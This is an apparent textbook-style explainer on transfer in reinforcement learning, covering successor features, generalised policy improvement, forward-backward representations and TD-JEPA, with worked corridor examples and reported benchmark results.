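Both studies found large gains in the training environment and much weaker effects in other environments. Their results differ on whether those weaker effects are usually positive. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores for Xi and colleagues and lowered them for Liu and colleagues. The starting models may explain the difference. Both of Liu's had already been trained on WebShop, so they had skills there to lose, while Xi's had not. The models also came from different families. All were small by 2026 standards, so neither study shows how much a much larger model would gain or lose.

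It is safest to treat a rising training score as weak evidence of how well the agent will do in other environments. The designer should keep at least one environment out of training and track the agent's score there.

### Features nobody thought to vary

All these methods depend on someone deciding what can change. Designers who search for high regret don't have to name the proxy, but the generator must still be able to vary it separately from the goal. ACCEL could not reveal that its agents ignored the cheese if every maze had cheese in the corner and no edit could move it. The designers of a grid world might never think to vary a list of valid actions, because they see it as part of the interface.

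Varying the known features can make an agent rely more on an unknown one. Suppose a designer puts the coin in a random cell of the corridor, but the drawing program always makes the coin's cell slightly brighter. Going right no longer works, but "go to the bright cell" earns the same reward as "go to the coin". An agent that learns to follow brightness will therefore score very well in training and in any test that uses the same drawing program.

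Environments built by different people are less likely to share an accidental feature. If the designer can get only a few, they are more useful for testing than as extra training data. When an agent fails in one of them, the designer can look for the feature responsible and add it to the list of things to vary.

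## Successor features: separating where behaviour leads from what is rewarded

Varied training can teach an agent to seek the right goal, but the agent still stores much of what it learns as values, each of which combines distance and reward in one number. With successor features, the agent instead learns one record of where a policy leads and another of how much reward each place gives. When only the reward changes, the agent can keep the first record and replace the second.

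### Counting future visits

Peter Dayan proposed the original version, the successor representation, in 1993. For a fixed policy $\pi$, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Di Ventura and colleagues write the number of visits to $s^+$ for an agent that starts in $s$ as

$$M^\pi(s,s^+) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s^+\}\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

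The term in braces counts 1 when the agent is in $s^+$ and 0 otherwise. With a discount of 0.9, being in a state now counts 1, being there one step later counts 0.9, and so on. For the policy "always right" in the corridor, the full table is:

| Starting cell | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 6.561 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
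| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that starts in cell 3 spends one step there, one step in cell 4, and the rest of its time in cell 5. Its discounted visits to cell 5 add up to $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$. The last column matches the values of the five cells when the reward is in cell 5, because each visit there earns 1.

To find the value of the policy under any other reward, multiply each entry in a row by the reward in that cell and add the results:

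$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s,s^+)\,r(s^+).$$

If cell 4 gives a reward of 2 and the other cells give nothing, "always right" is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ from cell 3. The agent can calculate this without trying the policy under the new reward.

### From states to features

An agent that sees the world through a camera can't keep a row for every possible image. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the states with features. A list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(s,a,s')$, describes each transition, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

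$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w.$$

The features stay the same from task to task, and the weights $w$ specify the task. One illustration is a producer whose goods (the features) stay the same while their prices (the weights) change.

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sum of the features that the agent will meet if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can be taken out of the sum of future rewards, which leaves

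$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

In the corridor, we can use one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. From cell 3, "always right" has the successor features $\psi = (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1)$, the same as the third row of the table. A reward of 1 in cell 5 corresponds to the weights $w = (0,0,0,0,1)$, and the dot product $\psi \cdot w$ is 8.1. This value depends on the distance to cell 5 only through $\psi$, because $w$ describes only the reward.

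Successor features also satisfy a recursive equation:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

In cell 3, the current features are $(0,0,1,0,0)$, and the next cell's successor features are $(0,0,0,1,9)$. Multiplying the next cell's successor features by 0.9 and adding the current features gives $(0,0,1,0.9,8.1)$ again. This calculation uses the ordinary equation for action values with features in place of rewards, so any algorithm that learns values can learn successor features. In the corridor, learning them would be like training five critics at once, each with a reward in a different cell.

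When the task changes, the agent has to find the new weights. It can do this by observing some rewards and choosing the weights that predict them with the smallest squared error. This is usually much easier than learning values, because it only involves immediate rewards. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the agent had a good estimate of a new reward function after 200 steps. But it still has to come across the reward, unless someone supplies the weights.

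### Combining the policies an agent already knows

Suppose the corridor agent has learned "always right" for a reward in cell 5 and "always left" for a reward in cell 1. The reward then moves to cell 4. From cell 3, the successor features of "always left" are $(8.1, 0.9, 1, 0, 0)$, so this policy is now worth 0. "Always right" is worth 0.9, because it passes through cell 4 only once.

Generalised policy improvement can do better than either. In each state, the agent works out what every action would be worth if it followed one of its known policies afterwards, and takes the action with the highest result:

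$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

In cell 3, moving right scores 0.9, staying 0.81 and moving left 0.729, so the agent moves right. In cell 4, the scores are:

| First action | Followed by "always right" | Followed by "always left" | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Move right | 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Move left | 1.81 | 1 | 1.81 |

Staying earns 1 now and 0.9 on the next step, before the known policy leaves. If the agent moves away, it returns to cell 4 a step later, when the reward counts for only 0.81. The agent therefore stays, makes the same comparison on the next step, and stays again. Its return from cell 3 is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, the best possible, although neither of its known policies ever stops in cell 4.

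"Always right" alone would have been enough for this goal. The second policy matters if the reward moves to cell 2 while the agent is in cell 5. Under "always right", every action in cell 5 scores 0, because the policy never goes back to cell 2. "Always left" passes through cell 2, so an agent that knows both policies goes left and stops at the reward.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the set, from every state. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value that any known policy gives for action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent follows the combined policy for one step and then collects $Q_{\max}$, it does at least as well as under any of the old policies, because the combined policy picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$. The same reasoning applies to each further step, and in the limit the agent follows the combined policy forever.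 In cell 4, staying starts with a score of 1.9. Following the combined policy for one more step raises this to $1+0.9\times1.9=2.71$, a second step raises it to 3.439, and the score approaches 10 as the steps continue.

If the estimated values can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens to

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The guarantee is only relative to the old policies, so the new policy can still be far from optimal. Suppose cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and cell 1 gives 0.2. In cell 1, staying scores 2 and moving right scores only 1.82, since neither known policy would stop in cell 4. The agent therefore stays in cell 1 forever and earns 2, as much as "always left" and more than "always right" (0.929). It could have earned 7.49 by walking to cell 4 and staying there. Adding a third known policy that stops in cell 4 would fix this.

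### Early experiments with rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated space with four rooms. Each agent started in one room and had to reach a goal in the farthest one, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. The 12 objects belonged to three classes. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began in which each class had a new reward between −1 and 1. The agents went through 250 tasks in a row and received a signal whenever the task changed.

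One version of the agent received four features, which showed whether it was touching an object of each class or had reached the goal. These features could express every reward in the experiment exactly. This agent's average return was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, a method that sometimes follows an old policy while learning a new one. Policy reuse earned roughly twice the return of ordinary Q-learning, which started each task from scratch.

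Other versions learned their features from data a Q-learning agent had collected in the first 20 tasks. They did well overall and reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features were active in more places and so gave a denser training signal. Conditions were favourable for learning features, because the agent's inputs contained enough information to recover the exact ones.

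Most of the lasting advantage came from combining policies through generalised policy improvement. Without it, the agent started ahead of policy reuse but finished at the same level. The method also tolerated some bad features. Performance declined gradually with added noise, or with 15 added worthless objects that had their own features.

The second experiment used a simulated arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on four targets, for 200,000 steps each, and its performance on the other eight also improved during training. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the designers had built the rewards of the eight test tasks into the agent. Its features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, and the weights specified which target was active. The agent still had to reach targets it had never practised, but it didn't have to discover what they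 were.

### One policy for each feature value

Barreto and colleagues left open which policies an agent should learn before it knows its future tasks. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) proposed an answer in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*. They describe the environment with features that can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. The agent divides each feature's range into bins and learns one policy for bringing each feature into each bin. None of this requires a reward from the environment.

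With $k$ features and $m$ bins each, there are $km$ policies to learn. For each feature, a goal either specifies one of the $m$ bins or leaves the feature unconstrained, so there are $(m+1)^k$ possible goals. With six features and nine bins, 54 policies cover a million goals.

Grimm and colleagues prove that generalised policy improvement can reach all of these goals, assuming that the policy for one feature leaves the others unchanged on average. They give a weight of 1 to each feature value that the goal requires. At each step, the agent pursues whichever missing value it can reach soonest. Values it has already achieved stay in place, so it eventually achieves them all. The theorem guarantees that the agent reaches the goal, but not that it takes the shortest route. It also doesn't cover tasks where the order of steps matters, such as cooking a meal.

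Experiments tested the idea in Spriteworld, a simple two-dimensional environment with an agent, a circle and a square. The agent could walk around and drag either object while standing on it. Some tasks only required the agent to reach a position, such as "top left", while the hardest required exact positions for both objects. Agents with prepared policies solved most tasks within about 50,000 steps, whereas a standard deep Q-network (DQN) that learned each task from scratch typically needed more than 400,000. These figures don't include the earlier practice without rewards, on which the paper sets no limit.

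The same method helped much less when the features were mixtures of the positions instead of the separate positions. Using fewer bins also reduced performance, because the agent had fewer policies to combine.

However, Grimm and colleagues gave the agent in these tests the true horizontal and vertical positions as features and left learned features for later work. Spriteworld also doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumption, because an agent has to change its own position to move an object. The results suggest the method can work when the assumption is only roughly true, but they come from one small environment with three training runs per condition.

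### Successor features describe a policy as well as an environment

Successor features depend on the agent's policy as well as the environment, although they do not contain the reward. If the agent goes to cell 4 and stays there, its successor features from cell 3 are $(0,0,1,9,0)$. Under the "always right" policy, they are $(0,0,1,0.9,8.1)$. The corridor and the first move are the same in both cases, but the different choice in cell 4 changes the successor features from cell 3.

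This dependence on the policy is the main limitation that Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) identify in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. A new reward usually changes the optimal policy, and the old successor features are wrong for the new one. They concluded that the old features are useful only as a starting point for learning the new ones.

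Their experiments used a 10-by-10 grid and an agent that kept a single set of successor features and continued to adjust it after each change of reward. When the goal moved by only one cell, this agent lost much less performance than one that learned values directly. In a harder test, the goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes. The agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for the agent that learned values directly.

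The second result depended on how the agent explored. After each change, it acted almost at random at first and gradually relied more on what it had learned. When Lehnert and colleagues instead fixed the share of random actions at 30%, the agent learned the first goal but then failed to reach goals in other corners within the 200-step limit, because its knowledge of the old policy interfered. It did well again only when a goal similar to the first one returned.

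Generalised policy improvement answers part of this objection, because the agent stores the successor features of several policies without overwriting them. But it only helps the agent reach places that those policies lead to. Suppose a side passage, two cells deep, leads off from cell 3, and neither "always left" nor "always right" goes down it. If the reward moves to the far end of the passage, every action in the corridor scores 0, even if the agent has a feature for that cell and knows the exact weights. A designer therefore has to choose both a set of features and a set of policies that covers the environment. The stored successor features also go out of date if the dynamics change.

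### Rewards that the features cannot express

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, or close to one, so features can contain the right information and still be inadequate. If the corridor agent's only features are the cell number and a constant 1, the predicted reward can't peak in the middle, just as a linear value function couldn't in the frozen test. The best fit to a reward in cell 3 is 0.2 in every cell, which gives the agent no reason to go anywhere.

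One feature per cell solves this problem, but it can't express a bonus for moving right, because that reward depends on the action. To include the bonus, the corridor would need a feature for each combination of cell and action, 15 in all. Bagot, Mets and colleagues note in *A Case for Representation-Based Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that much earlier work ignored this difficulty and used features of the state alone. They recommend features of the state and action together.

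Sometimes the features leave out what the new task needs. Suppose the designer includes features for cells 1 and 5 only. From cell 3, the successor features are $(0, 8.1)$ for "always right" and $(8.1, 0)$ for "always left". They are exact, and they work well for rewards at either end. But both features are 0 in cell 4, so if the reward moves there, the predicted reward for that cell is 0 whatever the weights. The best weights are then $(0,0)$, so every action in every cell scores 0. Learning more policies or training for longer would not help.

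A designer could easily end up with these features. According to Bagot and colleagues, researchers after 2018 increasingly used the rewards of the training tasks as the features. An agent trained on rewards in cells 1 and 5 would then have exactly the two features above. Bagot and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to reach red and green boxes and must now reach a blue one. No weighted sum of the red and green rewards equals the blue reward.

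Bagot and colleagues propose learning more general features instead. Besides predicting rewards, their network reconstructs the current state and predicts the next one, which encourages it to keep information that the training tasks don't need. They tested this on a version of the robot arm without the built-in distances to the test targets. The agent trained on five targets, and the tests included eight new targets and eight tasks that rewarded fast or slow joint movement. They report that the learned features transferred to kinds of tasks where features made from the training rewards failed.

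As learned features change during training, so do the targets that the successor features have to predict, and a large change makes the stored successor features useless. Using the training rewards as features avoids this because the rewards are fixed. Training the features separately from the policies can also produce features that predict rewards well but make poor successor features, which is one reason later methods learn the features and policies jointly.

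### How much the agent can lose

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the combined policy can fall short of the best possible one, for rewards that the features express exactly. Di Ventura and colleagues extend this bound to rewards that the features only approximate. If $r$ is the new reward, $w$ its fitted weights and $w_i$ the weights of the tasks for which the agent has learned policies, the loss is at most

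$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_i\lVert w-w_i\rVert+\max\lvert r-\phi^\top w\rvert+\lVert w\rVert\max_i\lVert\psi^{\pi_i}-\tilde\psi_i\rVert\right).$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list, $\tilde\psi_i$ is the agent's estimate of the successor features $\psi^{\pi_i}$, and the last maximum also covers all states and actions. The three terms in the brackets have different causes and need different remedies.

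The distance between the new task and the closest training task determines the first part, the inference error. Training on more tasks can reduce this error, but each additional policy takes up memory and has to be evaluated whenever the agent chooses an action. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from all the stored ones.

This part can be a poor guide to the actual loss. With one feature per cell, the weights for any two single-cell goals are $\sqrt2$ apart, so by this measure a reward in cell 4 is as far from one in cell 5 as from one in cell 1. After training on cells 1 and 5, the bound for cell 4 is $20\times\sqrt2\approx28.3$. No policy in this corridor can lose more than 10, and the combined policy loses nothing.

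The second part, the reward error, is the largest gap between the true reward and the one the features can express. With features for cells 1 and 5 only, a reward in cell 4 leaves a gap of 1. A designer can often detect this before running the agent by fitting the weights to the new reward and checking the remaining error. The data must include the places where the new reward occurs. If the error is large, the agent needs other features, because more policies or longer training won't reduce the error.

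The third part, the approximation error, consists of mistakes in the learned successor features. Even small mistakes can greatly reduce the agent's reward because it may repeat the same wrong choice at every opportunity. Suppose the reward is in cell 5 and the agent has learned "always right" for it, so the first two parts are 0. In cell 5, staying is worth 10 and stepping left is worth 9.1. If the estimates for cell 5 are wrong by 0.46, staying (or pushing into the wall) can appear worth 9.54 and stepping left 9.56. The agent then steps out and back forever and gets about 5.3 instead of 10.

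The example also shows which of the two papers is right about the third part. Di Ventura and colleagues omit the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ from it, which would limit the loss here to 0.46. The actual loss is about ten times as large, so the factor must apply to this part too, as in the theorem of Barreto and colleagues.

Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Di Ventura and colleagues measured all three in a grid world with four rooms and 104 cells, using blocks of cells as features. Smaller blocks reduced the reward error, which disappeared once the features could express every reward. But when the number of stored policies stayed fixed, the inference error grew, because the same few policies had to cover a larger space of possible tasks. A designer who adds features may therefore have to train more policies.

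## Learning one representation for every reward

An agent that stores successor features for a few policies can only recombine those policies. A more ambitious approach trains a single network to represent a good policy for every reward in a large family. The agent trains before anyone has chosen a task, then uses the new task's reward to select a policy.

### What counts as zero-shot

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent does no further training after it receives a new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues also rule out planning, in which the agent simulates the results of possible actions to work out new behavior. Further training or planning would create policies that the agent did not already have.

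Definitions usually also forbid "substantial computation", without setting a limit. Di Ventura and colleagues propose instant extraction as the strict standard, under which the computation needed to find the policy must not grow with the number of policies the agent holds. Generalised policy improvement fails this test because it compares scores from every known policy. With two policies and three actions, the corridor agent compares six scores in each cell, and with 100 policies it would compare 300. Many researchers still call the method zero-shot, and Di Ventura and colleagues leave such cases in a grey area.

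### How the methods differ

Direct methods use a network that takes a state, an action and a description of the reward, and outputs the best achievable value. Compositional methods learn parts, such as successor features, which the agent combines with the reward to calculate values.

A direct method needs a short description of the reward function, because a list of the rewards for every state would be far too long. If every task is to reach some state, the description can be that state, as in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Hilbert representations (HILP) place states in a learned space where distance reflects travel time, and describe a task as a direction in that space. Functional reward encoding uses a network to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a short vector. Any such compression can give two reward functions the same description, and the agent then acts the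 same way for both even if they call for different behavior.

Direct methods need invented rewards for training because the values they learn always depend on a reward. Compositional methods can train without rewards because an agent can learn which states a policy leads to without knowing how valuable those states are.

| | Invented rewards in training | No rewards in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as an input | goal-conditioned learning, HILP, functional reward encoding | impossible |
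| Learned parts, recombined | universal successor features, forward-backward representations | successor features with generalised policy improvement, proto successor measures |

Proto successor measures, in the last cell, capture what all policies have in common in the states they will visit. The agent still has to solve an optimisation problem to find a policy for each new reward, so this method isn't instant either.

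Universal successor features, which Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the stored set of policies with one network $\psi(s,a,w)$. The network takes a list of reward weights $w$ as an extra input and outputs the successor features of the best policy for those weights. Training uses many random values of $w$. For a new reward, the agent fits the weights as before and takes the action with the highest $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$. In the corridor, such a network could represent a policy that stops in cell 4, which neither "always left" nor "always right" does. But the designer still has to choose the features $\phi$ or train them with a separate objective, and the agent is limited to rewards that those features can express.

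### Forward-backward representations, step by step

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations (FB) in 2021 to avoid choosing features in advance. The method starts from the successor measure, which extends the table of future visits to continuous spaces. For a policy $\pi$, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to any set of states after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Dividing by how common each state is in the training data, $\rho(s^+)$, gives a density $m^\pi(s,a,s^+)$. The value of an action is then an average over the data:

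$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s^+\sim\rho}\left[m^\pi(s,a,s^+)\,r(s^+)\right].$$

If the corridor data covers all five cells equally, each cell's share of the data is 0.2, so the density is five times the number of discounted visits. Under "always right", an agent in cell 3 makes 8.1 discounted visits to cell 5, which gives a density of 40.5.

The next step is to split this density into two learned functions, each of which outputs $d$ numbers:

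$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+).$$

The forward function $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and the backward function $B$ describes a possible destination. The vector $z$, also $d$ numbers long, stands for a task. It selects the policy

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

FB can represent the corridor exactly with vectors of five numbers. $B$ has a 5 in the position of the destination cell and 0 elsewhere, and $F$ lists the expected visits to each cell. For $z=(0,0,0,0,1)$, the best policy goes to cell 5, and $F(3,\text{right},z)=(0,0,1,0.9,8.1)$. The dot product of this vector with $B(5)=(0,0,0,0,5)$ is the density of 40.5, and its dot product with $z$ is the value of 8.1. In this solution, FB amounts to universal successor features with one feature per cell. In a larger environment, training has to find $B$.

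Training uses recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$, random task vectors $z$, and destinations $s^+$ drawn separately from the data. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^\top\bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s)\right],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ takes in $s'$, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that training treats as fixed. The expected visits to a destination are 0.9 times the expected visits from the next state, plus 1 if the agent is already there. The squared term enforces the factor of 0.9, and the last term supplies the extra 1. In the corridor, the density for cell 5 is 45 from cell 4, so the target from cell 3 is $0.9\times45=40.5$.

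This formula contains no reward, but each random $z$ stands for an invented one. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues drew half of these vectors at random and built the other half from $B$. Touati and Ollivier's version also has a penalty that keeps the outputs of $B$ uncorrelated and on a fixed scale. The scale would otherwise be arbitrary, because doubling $F$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged.

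When a new reward arrives, someone labels a sample of states with it. The agent multiplies each state's $B$ by the state's reward and averages the results:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right].$$

Suppose the sample has two states from each corridor cell and the reward is 1 in cell 5. Eight of the ten states contribute nothing, and the other two each contribute $(0,0,0,0,5)$, so the average is $(0,0,0,0,1)$. The agent feeds this vector into the policy and walks right without updating any network.

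### The claim that this covers any reward

Touati and Ollivier proved that if the factorisation is exact for every $z$, this procedure gives the optimal policy for every bounded reward. Replacing the density in the formula for $Q$ with $F^\top B$ shows that the value of $\pi_{z_r}$ under the new reward is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. In every state, $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the action that maximises this value. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own true values can't be improved, so it is optimal.

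The proof assumes that the data includes every state, that there are enough labelled samples to compute $z_r$ accurately, and that the input to $B$ includes everything the reward depends on. It also assumes exact factorisation, which is the hardest condition to meet.

Zheng and colleagues (February 2026) prove that if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, exact factorisation takes at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The corridor has 15 such pairs. For a fixed policy, different rewards always give different values, so a task vector with fewer than 15 numbers cannot capture all the differences. If rewards depend only on the cell, five numbers are enough, as in the exact solution above. A continuous environment has infinitely many pairs, so no finite vector is exact.

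With too few dimensions, the representation encodes some nonzero rewards as zero. Suppose $B$ gives cells 1 and 5 the same vector, and the new reward is 1 in cell 5 and −1 in cell 1. Their contributions to $z_r$ cancel, so $z_r$ is zero and every action scores 0. The agent may end up in cell 1, earning −10, when it could have earned 10 in cell 5.

Zheng and colleagues prove that when the dimension is too small, a reward like this always exists and the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large. The error has no limit only because rewards can be scaled up without limit. For rewards between −1 and 1, no value in the corridor exceeds 10, so this kind of error can't exceed 10 either. But whatever the scale of the rewards, the agent has nothing to guide its choice of action.

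### A target that moves during training

FB has another difficulty even with enough dimensions, because $F$ has to predict where the policy $\pi_z$ leads, and $\pi_z$ depends on $F$. Each update to $F$ can therefore change the policy and so change what $F$ has to predict.

Ordinary value learning has a similar loop, but it is guaranteed to converge because each exact update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Zheng and colleagues show that FB lacks this property. In the corridor, swapping the first and last numbers in every output of both $F$ and $B$ leaves all the products $F^\top B$ unchanged, so the original and altered agents make identical predictions. But for $z=(0,0,0,0,1)$, the original agent leaves cell 1 to reach cell 5, while the altered one stays in cell 1, because the last number in its $F$ now counts visits there. Their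 predictions therefore differ after one update. This means the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply to FB, though FB may still converge in practice.

To see whether it does, they trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions. They gave it nine dimensions, enough for an exact solution, and calculated the successor measures exactly instead of estimating them from samples. After 100,000 updates, the error in the successor measure was still about 0.04. The predicted values also did not change correctly when every reward was rescaled or shifted by a constant.

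### Learning about one policy only

Zheng and colleagues propose one-step FB, which removes the loop by learning the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. The forward function no longer takes $z$ as an input, and the next action in the training formula comes from the data, so the target is fixed. To act, the agent still picks the action with the highest $F(s,a)^\top z_r$.

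In the three-state test, the one-step version's errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 updates, more than 100,000 times smaller than FB's. However, FB had to match policies that kept changing, while the one-step version had to match one fixed random policy. The result shows that the one-step target is much easier to learn, but it doesn't show whether the resulting policies are better.

The agent is not guaranteed to act optimally, because it chooses the best action on the assumption that it will follow the data-collecting policy afterwards. This is generalised policy improvement with only one known policy. Suppose that policy is "always left", and the data include enough other moves to show what every action does. If the reward is in cell 5, the agent moves right in cell 4 and stays in cell 5. But in cell 3 every action scores 0, because one step right followed by "always left" never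 reaches cell 5. Further rounds of improvement would fix this, but the method does only one. If the data came from an agent that moved at random, one round would be enough to reach any single cell.

How much this matters depends on the data and the task, so Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods in ten simulated robot domains, each with four or five tasks. One-step FB beat FB in eight. Their paper reports the average improvement in zero-shot scores as 24% in one place and a factor of 1.4 in another. Averaging the ten ratios of the published scores gives 1.43, but two domains account for much of the improvement. The score rose from 246 to 645 out of 1,000 on a four-legged robot, and from 10 to 22 out of 250 on a robot arm. Without those two, the average ratio is 1.18. In a domain where a robot arm moves a single cube, success rose only from 2% to 3%, well within the variation between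 runs.

### Separate encoders for states and tasks

In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) train two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a list of features. The state encoder $\phi$ provides the features the agent uses to predict and act, and the task encoder $\psi$ provides the features that rewards can depend on. (These symbols mean something different for successor features.) In their example, controlling a robot in a building requires joint positions and speeds, while its tasks may depend on the layout of the rooms.

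A third network, the predictor $T$, takes the state features, an action and a task vector. It learns to output the expected discounted sum of task features that the agent will meet under that task's policy. For a recorded transition, its target is

$$\psi(s')+\gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z).$$

The predictor's output is therefore the successor features of $\psi$. Another predictor works the other way, from task features to future state features, and its errors train the task encoder. Neither predictor requires image reconstruction or rewards.

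Both encoders could make every prediction correct by outputting zero for every input. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, training avoids this if the encoders are initialized well and the predictors learn much faster than the encoders. In practice, they also add a penalty that encourages each encoder's features to stay distinct.

If the learned parts reproduce the successor measures exactly and the policies are optimal for every weighted sum of task features, the agent gets the optimal policy for any reward. This again requires enough dimensions. The main proofs about what training learns also assume symmetric movement, meaning that under each policy the agent is as likely to go from one state to another as to go back. The "always right" policy breaks this assumption because it goes from cell 1 to cell 2 and never returns.

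The evaluation of TD-JEPA covered 65 tasks in 13 domains, with either physical measurements or camera images as input. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) tasks require moving simulated bodies and have a maximum score of 1,000. The OGBench tasks require reaching goals in mazes or handling objects, and are scored by the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks and input | FB | HILP | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA |
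|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC, images | 456 | 391 | 582 | 629 |
| DMC, measurements | 648 | 620 | 645 | 661 |
| OGBench, images | 39.9 | 32.6 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| OGBench, measurements | 39.0 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 |

BYOL-γ learns features that predict where the data-collecting policy leads, much as one-step FB does. TD-JEPA was clearly ahead of FB only on the DMC tasks with images. Elsewhere, the averages don't show how much the two methods differed on individual tasks. In the hardest maze with measurements as input, FB succeeded 51.6% of the time and TD-JEPA 20.2%. In a scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, TD-JEPA succeeded 38.4% of the time and FB 12.8%.

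A version of TD-JEPA with one shared encoder also did fairly well, though separate encoders did better more often than not. This modestly supports separating state and task features. The training objective doesn't force joint speeds into one encoder and room layouts into the other, so a designer shouldn't assume that the encoders have separated this information.

### The same method can score very differently

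Zheng and colleagues reimplemented TD-JEPA and FB for their own comparison. Both studies used three of the same simulated bodies, with measurements as input and scores out of 1,000:

| Body | FB, Zheng and colleagues | One-step FB, Zheng and colleagues | TD-JEPA, Zheng and colleagues | FB, Bagatella and colleagues | TD-JEPA, Bagatella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 316 | 812 | 785 |
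| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 | 673 | 689 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 461 | 596 | 691 |

FB scored at least twice as high in one study as in the other on all three bodies. The setups were not identical, so the gap may have several causes, possibly including network design. Bagatella and colleagues gave every method an explicit state encoder and tuned each over a similar range of settings. They report that this raised the image-based scores of two earlier studies' methods by factors of 1.3 and 2.4. On the walker and the cheetah, their FB agents scored about twice as high as one-step FB. One-step FB's advantage over FB could therefore shrink or disappear against a stronger version of FB.

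### Trading one error for another

Di Ventura and colleagues also tested universal successor features and FB in their four-room grid world, where they could calculate all three kinds of error exactly. They again varied the number of dimensions.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored successor features | grows with more dimensions | falls to zero | small |
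| Universal successor features | none | falls to zero | larger, and grows |
| FB | the largest part, but falls | none | larger, and grows |

Universal successor features have no inference error because they don't rely on a fixed set of stored policies. But one model has to represent the policies for all tasks, so it fits each of them less accurately. FB has no reward error because it never approximates the reward with chosen features, but its imperfect factorisation causes inference error. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this inference error is closely related to the reward error of the other methods, and both shrink as dimensions are added. The total error was similar for all three methods.

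The comparison used a small grid world and simple mathematical models in place of neural networks, so it can't show which method will work best on a robot. It does show why an agent may fail on rewards unlike those invented during training. With universal successor features and FB, the approximation error grew as the new task got farther from the nearest training task.

### What to check before using such an agent

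Data coverage comes first, because no task vector can make up for places missing from the data. The data needs variety in actions as well as states. If every record from cell 3 shows a move to the right, the network has to extrapolate where moving left leads, and the agent will choose left whenever that prediction is too optimistic. Bagatella and colleagues reduced this risk on OGBench, where coverage is lower, by penalising policies that stray from the recorded actions. The penalty also makes it harder for the agent to do anything new.

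The dimension determines which rewards the agent can tell apart. If one-step FB learns from random movement in the corridor with only four dimensions, and rewards depend on the cell, the best fit keeps the broader reward patterns but loses (0.31, −0.81, 1, −0.81, 0.31), which alternates from cell to cell. An agent in cell 3 could earn 10 under this reward by staying there, but this reward's task vector is zero. Designers should therefore be most careful with tasks that depend on fine detail, such as stopping at one exact spot between two hazards.

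As with stored successor features, a designer can check this in advance by fitting likely rewards, here with a weighted sum of $B$ or $\psi$. A large error on states left out of the fit suggests that the agent needs more dimensions. Zheng and colleagues used 50 for the moving robots and 128 for the mazes and object handling. More dimensions also give the agent more to learn, as the growing approximation error in the four rooms showed.

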